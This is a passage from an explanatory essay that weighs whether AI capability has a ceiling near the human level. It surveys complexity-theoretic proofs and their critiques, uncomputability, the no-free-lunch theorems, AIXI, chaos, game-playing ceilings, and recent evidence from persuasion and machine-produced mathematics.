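- A program that behaves like a person exists, and it fits into the available memory.
- The standard is very low. If people might do 20 of 100 possible things in a situation, a random choice is right 20% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat that only by a small margin, and the method has to produce such a program only some of the time.

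Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no tractable method exists even so. They connect Ingenia's task to an abstract puzzle about strings of 0s and 1s, each of which has a label, also 0 or 1. The solver knows that either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to find out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that it is intractable, assuming a conjecture that most experts believe. The rest of the argument is a proof by contradiction:

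1. Suppose a tractable method for Ingenia's task exists.
2. Give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and their labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the resulting program on new strings. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats a coin toss, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they almost certainly aren't.
5. This solves an intractable puzzle in a tractable number of steps, which is impossible. So the method can't exist.

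On this basis they predict that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human only until someone tests it rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the second step fails. Ingenia's method has to work only on human behaviour, but the puzzle's labels can come from almost anywhere, including a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no practical method finds a pattern. A method that learns how people behave may well fail on such data. If the method must work on arbitrary data, the theorem holds, but it is no longer about people. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are too hard to learn from examples.

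Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things that machines already do. The proof doesn't depend on how people behave, so someone could replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for photographs" and conclude that no program can learn to recognise images, though neural networks have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

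One way to repair the proof would be to show that human behaviour contains patterns as hard to learn as a hash function. People can, after all, carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper. But if the examples include what they write down along the way, the patterns may become much easier to learn. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour is unlearnable.

Even a repaired proof would have little bearing on whether AI progress will peak, because it would limit only how well AI can imitate people. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and became far stronger than human players.

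### Problems that defeat every mind

Some limits apply to every computer and, as far as anyone knows, to every person. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a second program that runs H on its own code. The second program would stop if H's output was "runs forever" and run forever if the output was "stops", so H would be wrong either way.

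Walsh notes that no increase in computing power can make such a problem solvable. Extra power also gives limited help with problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. If each additional item doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

However, most results of this kind concern the worst case. As far as anyone knows, finding the shortest route through a set of points is intractable in general, but in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. Much of AI consists of methods that usually work on problems like this, though Walsh adds that for some problems even a good approximation is too hard to find.

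Some of the limits are also unproven. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. These refutations may be wrong, and even a correct one would leave many problems very hard.

People are subject to the same limits. According to *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, the general problem of choosing a rational action has intractable special cases, so nobody can solve it perfectly in every situation. Cognitive scientists generally assume that people can do only what they can compute in a realistic time with limited resources. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls this assumption the "Tractable Cognition thesis".

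The no-free-lunch theorems set a different kind of limit. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other. For example, of all the possible binary sequences that begin 0, 0, 0, 0, half continue with a 0 and half with a 1. Across those sequences, a brilliant predictor gets the next digit right half the time, the same as a coin toss.

The theorems average over all possible worlds, but our world has regularities, and a learner does better here if its built-in assumptions match them. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose structure suits natural images. The theorems therefore can't show how well a machine could learn in this world, and they give people no advantage over machines.

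The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has described a theoretical best possible learner, called AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and treats simpler ones as more likely. It revises these probabilities after each observation, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No other agent achieves a higher average score across all these environments when simpler ones count for more, so intelligence in this sense has a maximum.

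No computer can run AIXI exactly. Better approximations come closer to the maximum, but Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, say that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter doubts that people are near the top of this scale but can't rule it out. He also says that a tiny numerical advantage near the top might still decide every contest, as fractions of a second do in sport.

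### What thought alone can't find out

Even AIXI has to learn from observations, and many observations take time. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that progress depends only on intelligence "thinkism". Kelly (2017), *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing papers. Biologists have to wait for living cells to age, and particle physicists need a collider. Simulations help, but they can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out.

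Every scientist faces this limit, but people often fail to make full use of the data they already have. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Nobody explained the difference satisfactorily until Albert Einstein did in 1915. A more intelligent reasoner might have explained it sooner, although Einstein also relied on mathematics that was new or unknown in 1859.

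Better measurements don't always help much, either. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every 1.5 days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size. Measurements a thousand times as precise reduce the initial error a thousandfold. It then takes about ten doublings to grow back, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the forecast stays useful for only about 15 days longer:

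log₂(1,000) × 1.5 days = 9.97 × 1.5 days ≈ 15 days

Measurements a million times as precise would extend a weather forecast by only 30 days. The gain in the real atmosphere would probably be smaller, because errors at the scale of a single cloud grow much faster than errors in a large storm system. No forecaster, however intelligent, can avoid this. But the limit is above the human level, since computer forecasts are useful for about ten days, much longer than a person could manage unaided.

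Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that this kind of complexity makes human-level AI mathematically impossible. They hold that no model can capture human behaviour, because people are complex systems. They add that machines would have to act in "non-ergodic" environments, where, roughly, even a very long record of the past isn't a fair sample of what could happen next.

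But a machine doesn't have to predict what a particular person will do to think as well as that person. It has to cope with an unpredictable world, which people do without an exact model of it. Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising benchmark scores, because models may have seen the questions in training, tests contain errors, and developers optimise for them. These are fair criticisms of many benchmarks, and practice on similar puzzles may well have raised scores on ARC-AGI. The criticisms apply much less to chess, where a program has to beat an opponent who can choose new moves.

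### Games with a perfect score

Some tasks have a limit that is easy to find. Noughts and crosses ends in a draw if both sides play well, which most children soon learn to do. Hutter points out that in a world consisting only of this game, no thinker, however fast, could behave more intelligently than a player who had mastered it.

In draughts, the best human players had almost reached the limit of skill. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and in 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play on both sides leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost only about seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995, so a better player could hardly have improved on his results. Two of those losses were to Schaeffer's program Chinook.

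Chess has a perfect strategy in theory, since a player could follow every line to its end and work backwards, but no practical computer could do this. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The best programs are rated around 3,600. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a 700-point gap on a single scale would mean that Carlsen scored about 2% against such a program. The top programs now draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so they may be getting close to perfect play. If so, chess skill has a ceiling several hundred points above the best human players.

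Machines passed the human champions in chess in 1997 and in Go in 2016, and they kept improving in both games without slowing down at the human level.

### The case for a limit near the human level

Few tasks outside games have a known perfect strategy, so the distance to the limit is usually a matter of judgement. Chollet, who later created ARC-AGI, argued in a 2017 essay that no mind can be much more capable than its surroundings allow. He pointed out that people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things, and that most human ability depends on language, books and tools left by earlier generations. He added that science as a whole already improves itself, yet its progress has been roughly steady while its resources have grown exponentially.

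The forum post *Limits to Learning* takes this further, arguing that people and chimpanzees differ little in individual intelligence. On this view, people stand apart because they instinctively imitate each other, which lets useful discoveries build up over generations. Nobody invents counting alone, for instance. A machine would also have to collect new knowledge by trial and error, so thinking alone couldn't take it far ahead of the culture that trained it.

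Kelly asks what evidence there is that human intelligence isn't already the maximum. He argues that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so intelligence probably is too. He also denies that intelligence is a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make it more intelligent overall. He expects many kinds of machines to surpass people in some ways, but no single machine to surpass them in everything, because every design involves trade-offs.

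Two other suggestions also imply a limit. In 2025, Jeffrey Arle, a neurosurgeon, proposed a thesis of "asymptotic intelligence", in which intelligence would approach a maximum with smaller and smaller gains. Others suggest that only a finite part of reality matters to any goal, so more intelligence wouldn't help once a mind has taken in everything relevant and drawn the right conclusions. An engineer who plans a bridge, for example, needs to know about the traffic, the soil and the strength of steel, but not the colour of the cars.

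### Why the limit is probably higher

These arguments make it plausible that a limit exists, but they give little indication of where it is. Speed is finite, as Kelly says, yet light travels about 25 million times as fast as the best sprinter. Similarly, if intelligence approaches an asymptote, people could be at 90% of the maximum or at 1%. The relevant part of reality can also be finite and still be far too much for a person to take in. A human cell contains thousands of kinds of protein, and nobody can keep track of how a new drug affects all of them at once.

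The argument from culture is better, but it also shows how machines could get ahead. A person needs about twenty years to absorb a culture's knowledge, most of which has to pass through speech and writing. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy an AI system together with everything it has learned, and that similar systems can directly share what they learn. A million copies could each try something different and pool the results. They would still have to wait for experiments, but they could run many at once and would lose less of what they found than people do.

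Kelly is right that a machine can be superhuman and still have strange gaps. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. But trade-offs don't always favour specialists. AlphaZero used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with separate training for each, and beat the strongest existing program in all three. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but argues that the same is true of animals, and humans are still far more capable than chimpanzees.

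The brain's limits of size, energy and signal speed are biological. They are unrelated to undecidable problems or chaos, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had stopped human evolution just short of the greatest possible intelligence.

Greater speed and size alone may not take AI past the human level. Walsh argues that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. He sees no reason to think that people are at or near the limit of intelligence, but little reason to think the limit must be far above them. Genewein and colleagues, however, consider a plateau at or near the human level unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems working together. They work for a company that hopes to build such systems, but they also list things these systems still couldn't do, including predicting chaotic processes and solving undecidable problems.

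### Persuasion and mathematics

Games have exact rules, so results from them don't show what happens in more open-ended work. Persuasion has no such rules and depends on understanding people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results count against the idea that machines surpass people only where a program can check the answer. Persuasion may still have a limit, since some listeners will never change their minds, whoever is talking.

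The evidence from mathematics is potentially stronger but less certain. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This makes an error in the proof very unlikely, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. One of the most ambitious results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had not gone through the standard procedure, according to TNW.

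Until mathematicians check the main results, the manuscripts are weak evidence that a machine has surpassed the best people. If the results are correct, the model has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, in the subject where Lucas and Penrose thought people had a permanent advantage.
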